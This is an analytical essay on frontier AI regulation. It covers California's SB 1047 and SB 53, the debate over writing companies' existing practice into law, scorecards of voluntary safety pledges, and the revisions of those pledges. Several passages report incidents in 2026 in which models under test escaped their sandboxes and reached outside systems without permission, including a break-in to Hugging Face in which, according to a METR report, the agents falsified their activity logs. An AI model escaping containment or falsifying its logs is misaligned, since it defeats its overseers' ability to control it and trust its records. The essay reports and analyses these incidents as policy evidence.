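Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. His argument resembles the approach that IBM had recommended to the Senate in 2023. Senator Hirono objected to that approach because the same model can serve harmless and harmful purposes, and her objection applies here too.

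Newsom's last reason for vetoing the bill was that AI rules should keep pace with the technology and be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, though he did not say how much evidence would be enough. He pointed to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and to risk analyses by his own agencies.

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom had held that California needed binding rules, but his veto left the companies' voluntary commitments in place with no state law to back them. According to Wiener's office, Newsom also convened a working group on frontier models that September. He signed SB 53 a year later.

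## Whether existing practice should be written into law

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, Senator Wiener replied that the bill only asked companies to do what they had already promised. If a company already follows the practice it describes, a law requiring that practice should cost it little. A company that objects that the law would cost a great deal is therefore probably doing less than it describes.

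Anthropic did not object to writing existing practice into law when Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. In a letter, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill (September 2025). Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had managed its safety testing while growing fast and making a profit, so other large companies could do the same.

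The dilemma, though, leaves out the burden that being legally bound adds to the burden of the practice itself. A woman who calls her mother every Sunday might still refuse to sign a contract that fines her for each missed call. Most of the industry's objections to SB 53 concern this added burden.

Aldwick, the careful developer invented earlier, has pledged to check before release whether each new model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, and it keeps the pledge. Outside biologists run a four-week trial that costs $3 million. Aldwick pays for the trial with or without a law, so only the cost that the law adds counts against writing the practice into law.

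### What SB 53 turned into law

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten matters, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year. Besides its report on each new model, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk.

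None of this obliges Aldwick to run a biological trial. But if Aldwick's framework promises one, Aldwick has to run it.

Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that SB 53 "codifies" the voluntary commitments of developers like Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill does codify the promise these companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework. They also promised there not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 contains no such prohibition, so that promise binds a company in California only if the company repeats it in its framework.

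The design came from the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own precautions and outsiders check them. In the summer of 2025, legislators cut back much of the checking. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, and the committee's analysis also describes the changes as a response to the bill's opponents.

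| Provision | Summer 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summary sent to the state |
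| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical risks |
| Who updates the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

The lower penalty matters most to a company that is tempted to skip a test. Suppose each week of delay costs Aldwick $20 million in lost sales, so that skipping the trial saves $83 million, including the biologists' fees. The original maximum fine of $10 million would have taken back about an eighth of that, while the new maximum would take back just over a hundredth. Fines could add up if the company committed several violations at once, and a public lawsuit by the Attorney General might hurt it more than the fines would. But a law that deters mainly through bad publicity still relies on the company's concern for its reputation, which is the supposed weakness of voluntary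 commitments.

### What the duty would cost a company that already tests

*Legal exposure.* In September 2025 CalChamber and two other trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, complained of "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation. The $1 million is a maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A fine that large would be harsh if Aldwick ran its trial properly but left the results out of its release report by mistake. But if Aldwick skipped the trial, a 60-day grace period would let it sell an untested model for two months, and if it had published the weights, nobody could recall them. California could have granted a grace period for paperwork errors but not for skipped tests. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, according to the National Law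 Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so Aldwick need not fear many private lawsuits over its framework.

The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. It asked whether the 15 days start when a company suspects an incident or only when it confirms one, and said that writing reports would take staff away from the emergency. The August text it was responding to also required a company to report the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. If Aldwick's trial had shown that a new model helped amateurs, Aldwick would have had 15 days to tell the state, even though nobody had been hurt. Legislators then dropped that requirement and let companies amend their incident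 reports as they learn more. These changes removed much of the burden, but dropping the threshold requirement also removed what might have been the state's earliest warning.

Biological tests go out of date, as Anthropic found when its models began to pass most of its quick ones. A statute that named particular tests could force Aldwick to keep paying for a trial that no longer measured anything. Amodei told KQED that SB 1047's "precise tests" would have been too rigid, although the bill's final text did not specify any. SB 53 doesn't specify any either, so Aldwick can replace its trial whenever it likes, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

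It can also drop the trial on the same terms. On a literal reading, Aldwick could do so on 1 March, release its model a week later and publish the change at the end of the month. Its release report would still have to summarise whatever assessment Aldwick had made.

The Business Software Alliance warned that a detailed public safety plan could become "a roadmap for bad actors". This is a serious worry in biology, where publishing the questions that Aldwick's model answered too well would help the people Aldwick wants to stop. But Aldwick can disclose that it ran a trial, who ran it and whether the model crossed the threshold without revealing those questions. SB 53 lets companies redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

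CalChamber and its allies thought it would be safer not to require the information. They also pointed out that criminals and foreign governments might try to steal the confidential summaries that companies send to the state. That is a fair concern and a reason for the state to guard the summaries closely, but without them it would have nothing to check the companies' claims against.

Writing existing practice into law gives companies an incentive to promise less, and this drawback is the hardest to remove. Aldwick's framework says that outside biologists will run a four-week trial of every new model. Its lawyers would prefer it to say that Aldwick "assesses biological risks using appropriate methods", a promise that is almost impossible to break. While the pledge was voluntary, the detailed wording earned Aldwick some goodwill, and the company risked only embarrassment if it broke the pledge.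 Under SB 53 it also risks a penalty, which a rival with vaguer wording avoids. A law meant to improve frameworks could therefore lead a careful company to publish a worse one.

A legislature can set a minimum, for example by requiring every large developer to have outsiders test for biological risks. But the more precisely it describes the test, the more it risks locking in a bad one. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care would have avoided this risk, but OpenAI and the trade groups opposed that bill too.

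A company can therefore object to having its practice written into law and still be keeping its promises, so the second half of Wiener's dilemma fails as a general rule. It works better against particular objections. Aldwick has good reasons to resist a statute that prescribes its trial in detail, but hardly any to resist one that requires it to say truthfully whether the trial took place.

### What a law adds to a practice that companies already follow

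If Aldwick already tests its models, the law does most of its work on other companies, or on Aldwick in a worse year.

Its careless rival Brant never signed a pledge. If Brant has used enough computing power and has enough revenue, SB 53 still requires it to publish a framework and follow it. But if Brant's yearly revenue is only $200 million, it has to disclose little more than its model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. CalChamber and its allies criticised this gap, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. Business groups rarely complain that a law is too easy on small companies, and they may have hoped to defeat the bill rather than widen it. They were still right about the risk, since a pathogen made with the help of a small company's model would be just as deadly. The working group had also warned against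 thresholds based on a developer's size.

Before 2026, Aldwick could have stopped its trials without telling anyone. Now it has to publish the change and give a reason, which allows journalists, customers and legislators to object. Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting the bill, writing that without it, competition could increasingly tempt companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

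The ban on false statements covers what a company says about its trial, including whether it runs one. The Federal Trade Commission could already act if Aldwick deceived its customers, but SB 53 lets California act on its own and directly covers claims about catastrophic risk.

A legal duty also gives employees a violation to report. The working group noted that many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not be illegal. Under SB 53 it is illegal, at least for a large developer. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical risks. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that this excludes freelancers, outside partners, board members and thousands of more junior staff.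 Aldwick's biologists would be the first to know if the company hid a bad result, but SB 53 does not protect them because they are contractors.

### OpenAI's request for deemed compliance

In August 2025, while legislators were still amending SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat AI developers as compliant with state law if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal safety agreement. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, argued that the EU code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that OpenAI (2025) said had made it dramatically harder to build housing in the state.

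The dilemma about existing practice also applies here. If the European requirements really are similar, a company that meets them has already done most of the work for California, and a state law would add little to its costs. Lehane's complaint about inconsistency was stronger. Two authorities might want Aldwick to report the same biological trial in different formats and on different dates, which would cost money without making anyone safer.

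A state can solve that problem by accepting the same paperwork, and SB 53 partly does so. A developer can put the information required for its release report in its system card, the document in which companies usually describe a new model and its safety tests. The law's narrow deemed-compliance clause does something similar for incident reports, but SB 53 lacks the general exemption OpenAI wanted.

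*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack essay by nomadsvagabonds, calls OpenAI's proposal substitution presented as harmonisation. Harmonised rules share definitions and forms, but each authority keeps its power to enforce them. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would have given up that power. The essay adds that the EU code is voluntary and mainly provides information to regulators and customers, whereas SB 53 requires publication. It also notes that agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, are voluntary, concentrate on national security and need not produce public results.

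Aldwick's biological pledge is a favourable case for OpenAI, because federal testers might well run a better trial than Aldwick's own. But an agreement to let CAISI test a model does not oblige Aldwick to act on the result, and Lehane's letter did not explain what would happen if Aldwick ended the agreement. The European route is somewhat safer than the essay implies, because a company that signs the code remains subject to the EU's AI Act, which carries fines.

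### The first dispute under the law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first prominent accusation of a violation came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had said it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

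OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

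The Midas Project was not satisfied. OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and the group noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

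OpenAI may be right about what its framework meant, but it settled the question itself, in a document it published with the model. Before 2026, critics could only have complained about that. A court could now decide what the framework required before OpenAI clarified it, and whether the clarification changed those requirements.

The dispute also supports the industry's warning about legal exposure, because a loosely worded sentence in a company's own policy could now lead to a fine. Other companies could avoid the same trouble by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He summarized it as letting a company adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as the company follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

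Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated the documents they publish to satisfy the statute from their voluntary policies. This partly removes the incentive to promise less. Aldwick could promise a general biological assessment in its statutory framework and keep the four-week trial in a voluntary policy, where it can be ambitious without risking a fine. But California could not then enforce the more demanding promise. The ban on misleading statements should still prevent Aldwick from claiming to run a trial it has abandoned.

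### Incidents that the law did not cover

California's reporting duty did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these harms from the break-in. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI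 was running.

It is unclear whether that exclusion applies, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, and deceiving OpenAI is a different behaviour. METR's report on the incident, published after Snow spoke, found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. California would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be difficult.

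The July 2025 draft of the bill might have covered the break-in, because it also required companies to report a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Legislators later narrowed the requirement to death or bodily injury. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would also have applied to the break-in.

Codifying existing practice was unlikely, by itself, to cover an incident in which a model escaped from a test. In 2025 the leading developers already published safety frameworks and system cards, and SB 53 made those practices compulsory. But they had no established practice of reporting such escapes to the state, so the legislature had none to codify. Legislators who start from what companies already do will tend to write laws about the risks those companies have already thought of.

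Even the duties that SB 53 does impose are hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Without an audit, the state relies mostly on documents that the companies write. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a yearly summary of critical incidents, but it may contain very little if few events meet the definition.

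Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still consider the law a critical first step because it produces evidence about risks while the technology is changing too quickly for anyone to be sure which rules would work. They also want California to improve its capacity for outside assessment and ensure the government hears about serious incidents. Wiener expects the law to change too. In February he predicted that audits might return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

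### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed laws on the same model, and OpenAI supported both. The Next Web describes their requirements as stronger than California's.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires a safety framework and incident reports. The version the legislature sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and it protected contractors who blow the whistle. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, it did not require a report with each new model.

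Illinois's SB 315 adds the independent audit that California dropped. For a pledge like Aldwick's, the audit may matter more than the size of the fine. An auditor can routinely ask to see the results of the biological trial, while California's Attorney General would first need reason to suspect that Aldwick had never run it.

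## Whether companies have kept their pledges

Researchers checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish. Nobody had the power to ask a developer for its test results, as an auditor can under Illinois's law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public disclosures to score all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments.

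### Scoring the White House commitments

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping to the original wording. The promise to guard model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company describes its security for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point on a question if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

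The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the score |
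|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Companies that make no audio or images scored full marks by default |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with government |
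| Red teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the text names |
| AI for society's challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Watermarking would have scored highest even without the default marks, since the eight companies that do make audio or images averaged 83.9%. Many of them follow an industry standard for labelling content, and six sit on its steering committee. The pledge may not have changed their behaviour, because they might have adopted the standard anyway.

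Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The averages differ because Palantir scores zero in one place and full marks in another. Wang and colleagues also write that no company received full marks, so they probably intended 17%.

### What public disclosure can show

A score of zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, and secrecy about security is often sensible. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard. The 17% therefore does not show that most signatories leave their models exposed. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for security, so a company can evidently disclose useful information about its security without helping thieves.

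A company that publishes no reports on its new models has broken its promise to do so, unless it has released no model powerful enough for the promise to apply. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard.

The scoring was generous in other ways. Wang and colleagues credited a company for a step in the right direction even if it also did something contradictory. Meta, for example, earned its point on protecting children by partnering with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also earned points for describing a practice, whether or not their staff followed it.

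The results are better for the argument from corporate culture than the average suggests. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for advanced AI safety, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. A defender can fairly say that the companies closest to the danger took their promises more seriously. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned the point most closely related to safety culture, which was for empowering the trust and safety team with adequate resources or the authority to act.

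### The Seoul promise and a harsher scorecard

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by early 2025, which is easier to check than a pledge to "empower" people. METR's list of published frameworks, compiled in December 2025, includes ten of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu are missing. Ten is a respectable number given that the companies faced no penalty for failing to publish, but more than a third of the signatories had apparently not kept a simple promise with a deadline.

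More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

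xAI is the most useful case for judging what a published framework is worth. It signed in Seoul and published its framework, so it kept that promise. The panel nevertheless found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting the danger thresholds in xAI's framework to its decisions about releasing models. A count of published frameworks would put xAI level with Anthropic.

The grades should be discounted somewhat. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies did what they had promised, whereas the institute's panel asked whether companies were doing enough, so a company could keep every promise and still get a C. The institute also has its own views, and companies earn credit on one indicator for answering its survey and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. One of the seven graders runs Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB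 53. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated could reasonably ignore the letter grades and look at the ranking, which puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on top, as the earlier study did.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that its index may undervalue safety culture because it concentrates on documented practices. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. The index would therefore underrate a company with careful staff and poor paperwork, and overrate one with the reverse.

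### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

A company can avoid breaking a pledge by changing it first. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

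Anthropic made the most explicit change, in February 2026. Its main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would lead AI development. It also said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not make a strong public case for other companies or governments to act, and that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it said that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards it had planned for later models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

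Anthropic wrote that it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. The two GovAI analysts disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively. They reasoned that Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use an exception in its small print, or drop the pledge and explain why, and they preferred the last option. They also pointed out that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard and would now publish a report every three to six months explaining why it considered its risks acceptable.

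Because of that exception, Anthropic's written pledge was always conditional, which matters for deciding whether the company broke it. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

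Many people, including some Anthropic employees, had understood the policy differently. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an admission that people could easily take the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times and had invited outsiders to hold the company to it. If a legislator had asked in 2024 whether the pledge was binding, someone who had overlooked the exception might well have sincerely said yes.

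The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The same policy had led Anthropic to build the biological safeguards it still uses, so some observers went too far in concluding that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. But if the most safety-minded developer drops its central promise when it becomes hard to keep, legislators have good reason to discount similar promises from other developers.

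In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

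Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, as in the case of Aldwick and Brant. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, yet this is when a legislator would most want to know that a careful company will hold back.

Some earlier revisions drew less attention. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it exempted itself from having to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It explained that few employees could steal a model, and that misuse was more likely to come from users who bypassed its safeguards. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first activated its stricter safeguards and had to meet it, and it did not need any outsider's approval to do so.

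GovAI's sharpest criticism of Anthropic was that it should be pushing harder for regulation if, as it argues, no company can solve the problem alone. Anthropic's own policy supports this criticism, because Anthropic writes there that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. A lobbyist therefore can't accurately cite the policy as proof that companies can manage by themselves.

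### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 critics singled out a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. They also objected that OpenAI had changed testing models for the ability to spread disinformation from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion needs society-wide remedies and does not meet its definition of severe harm.

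A less noticed passage, which may matter more than the special clause, has OpenAI's internal safety group consider, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. Rivals' behaviour can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the special clause or announcing anything. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

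Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a comparison with other developers' models in its main test for accepting risk. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little danger if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also treat its security as adequate if it matches the security that others apply to similar models. The passage does not require Google to tell anyone when it relies on such a comparison. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the document, welcomed its new, lower warning thresholds and stronger security standard, but found that it still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

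There is less evidence that Meta has a clause like OpenAI's or Google's. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the four companies that weakened their pledges to pause, but says only that "some" of the four cite their competitors, which may not include Meta.

The reasoning behind these clauses holds for a single company, since a dangerous model from Aldwick adds less risk once Brant has released a similar one. But if Aldwick then releases its model without safeguards, a third developer can cite both models to justify doing the same. If Brant later repairs its safeguards, the other two will already have relied on its earlier carelessness as an excuse for leaving theirs off. OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. Google's framework says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, which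 is a reason to want a rule that binds them all.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems without permission. These incidents did not break the 2023 commitments, which contained no promise to keep a model confined during a test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring their ability to hack, which it had promised to do. The incidents still count against the claim that developers manage catastrophic risks well. A careless team might explain one such failure, but these happened at four leading companies, all of which had published safety frameworks.

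The disclosures count in the companies' favour, but they are weaker evidence of openness than they seem, because the victim of an intrusion may go public first. Reporting a near miss known only to a company's own staff would be stronger evidence.

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. This report bears most directly on safety culture because, if it is accurate, employees saw the weakness and managers did not act. Outsiders could not have learned this from any published framework, and neither scorecard could have measured it.

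But companies have also stopped work when no law or regulator required it. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training after the incidents, and in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an expensive step for a company preparing to sell shares.

Anthropic's pause is the more surprising of the two because the company had dropped its pledge to pause only months earlier. Evidently a company can behave better than its written promises require, and critics who read the February revision as proof that Anthropic would never pause were wrong. But this also makes written promises, which legislators had been asked to rely on, a poor guide to what a company will do.

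Outside pressure makes the pauses harder to interpret. By the time OpenAI shelved its model, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a disclosure law, and a bill for compulsory audits was before the House. A company that expects regulation has reason to show that it can control itself, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its caution would remain without that threat.

The pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work and fixed faults they had already found. Earlier in the year, both companies had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would do so only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. None offered to go first, and none defined what would start or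 end such a pause. It remains unknown whether OpenAI or Anthropic would stop for a year while a rival carried on, which is the situation the abandoned pledges addressed.

Other decisions from 2026 also provide mixed evidence. Anthropic at first restricted access to its Mythos system, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with stronger safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The order does not prove that the safeguards were poor, but it shows that the government did not treat the company's judgement as final.

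Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, which it worried could be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. When an interviewer pressed Amodei on whether Anthropic's model had played a part in a strike that reportedly killed many civilians, he conceded that he did not know how it had been used, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

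Most of the favourable evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-scoring companies in both studies. The forecast also has to hold for xAI, which failed the institute's index and, for the first time since the index began, did not return its survey.

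## The claim that rules lag the technology

Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. No legislature revises a statute that often, and opponents of binding rules have made this difference one of their main arguments. A legislator can accept the argument without trusting the companies' motives, as long as she expects them to use their speed to keep up with the danger.

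### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the pacing problem by lawyers, engineers and ethicists. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while the law is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures deadlock and agencies and courts take longer to act. He argues that this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none.

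Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would have to know what to put in it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In his example, the car's design was still easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

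Collingridge concluded that society should prefer decisions it can cheaply reverse. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that reversibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing about a technology cannot tell how much reversibility is worth paying for. He thought people can foresee some, but not all, of the effects of most technologies. The electric car was new in 1990, for instance, but people could forecast its effects much better than anyone could have forecast the car's in 1908. Similarly, in 2024 nobody could measure the chance that a frontier AI model would help someone make a pathogen, but developers and legislators had already identified the danger.

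### Too late, out of date or too early

The complaint that law lags technology combines the claims that legislators act late, that rules go out of date, and that early rules lock in bad practice. These claims support different conclusions, and it is hard to argue that legislators are both too slow and too early with the same bill.

Part of the case for voluntary pledges in 2023 was that federal regulation could not keep up with new models. Sanger recalled that the companies agreed to monitor themselves for this reason. But slow legislatures have a reason to start early, as Senator Wiener argued when he defended SB 1047. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported him saying that, apart from banning TikTok, "Congress has passed no major technology regulation since computers used floppy disks", so California had to get ahead of foreseeable risks. California itself was not especially slow. SB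 1047 passed both houses within seven months, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, who opposed it, wrote that she had not expected it to move quickly.

Lofgren thought California was acting too early. In her August 2024 letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations that the bill relied on "significantly underdeveloped". Developers could not yet use any standardised evaluation to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, although the bill's liability provisions depended on such judgements. She also wrote that firms would have to follow industry and NIST guidance that did not yet exist. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had read the bill more mildly, as requiring developers to "consider" guidance from state agencies. Lofgren asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

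She was right that the tests were missing, but waiting might not have produced them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes how lengthy arguments over whether a control is feasible can help make it feasible, because they clarify the question while innovators demonstrate new methods. A legal duty to test a model similarly gives someone a reason to develop the test.

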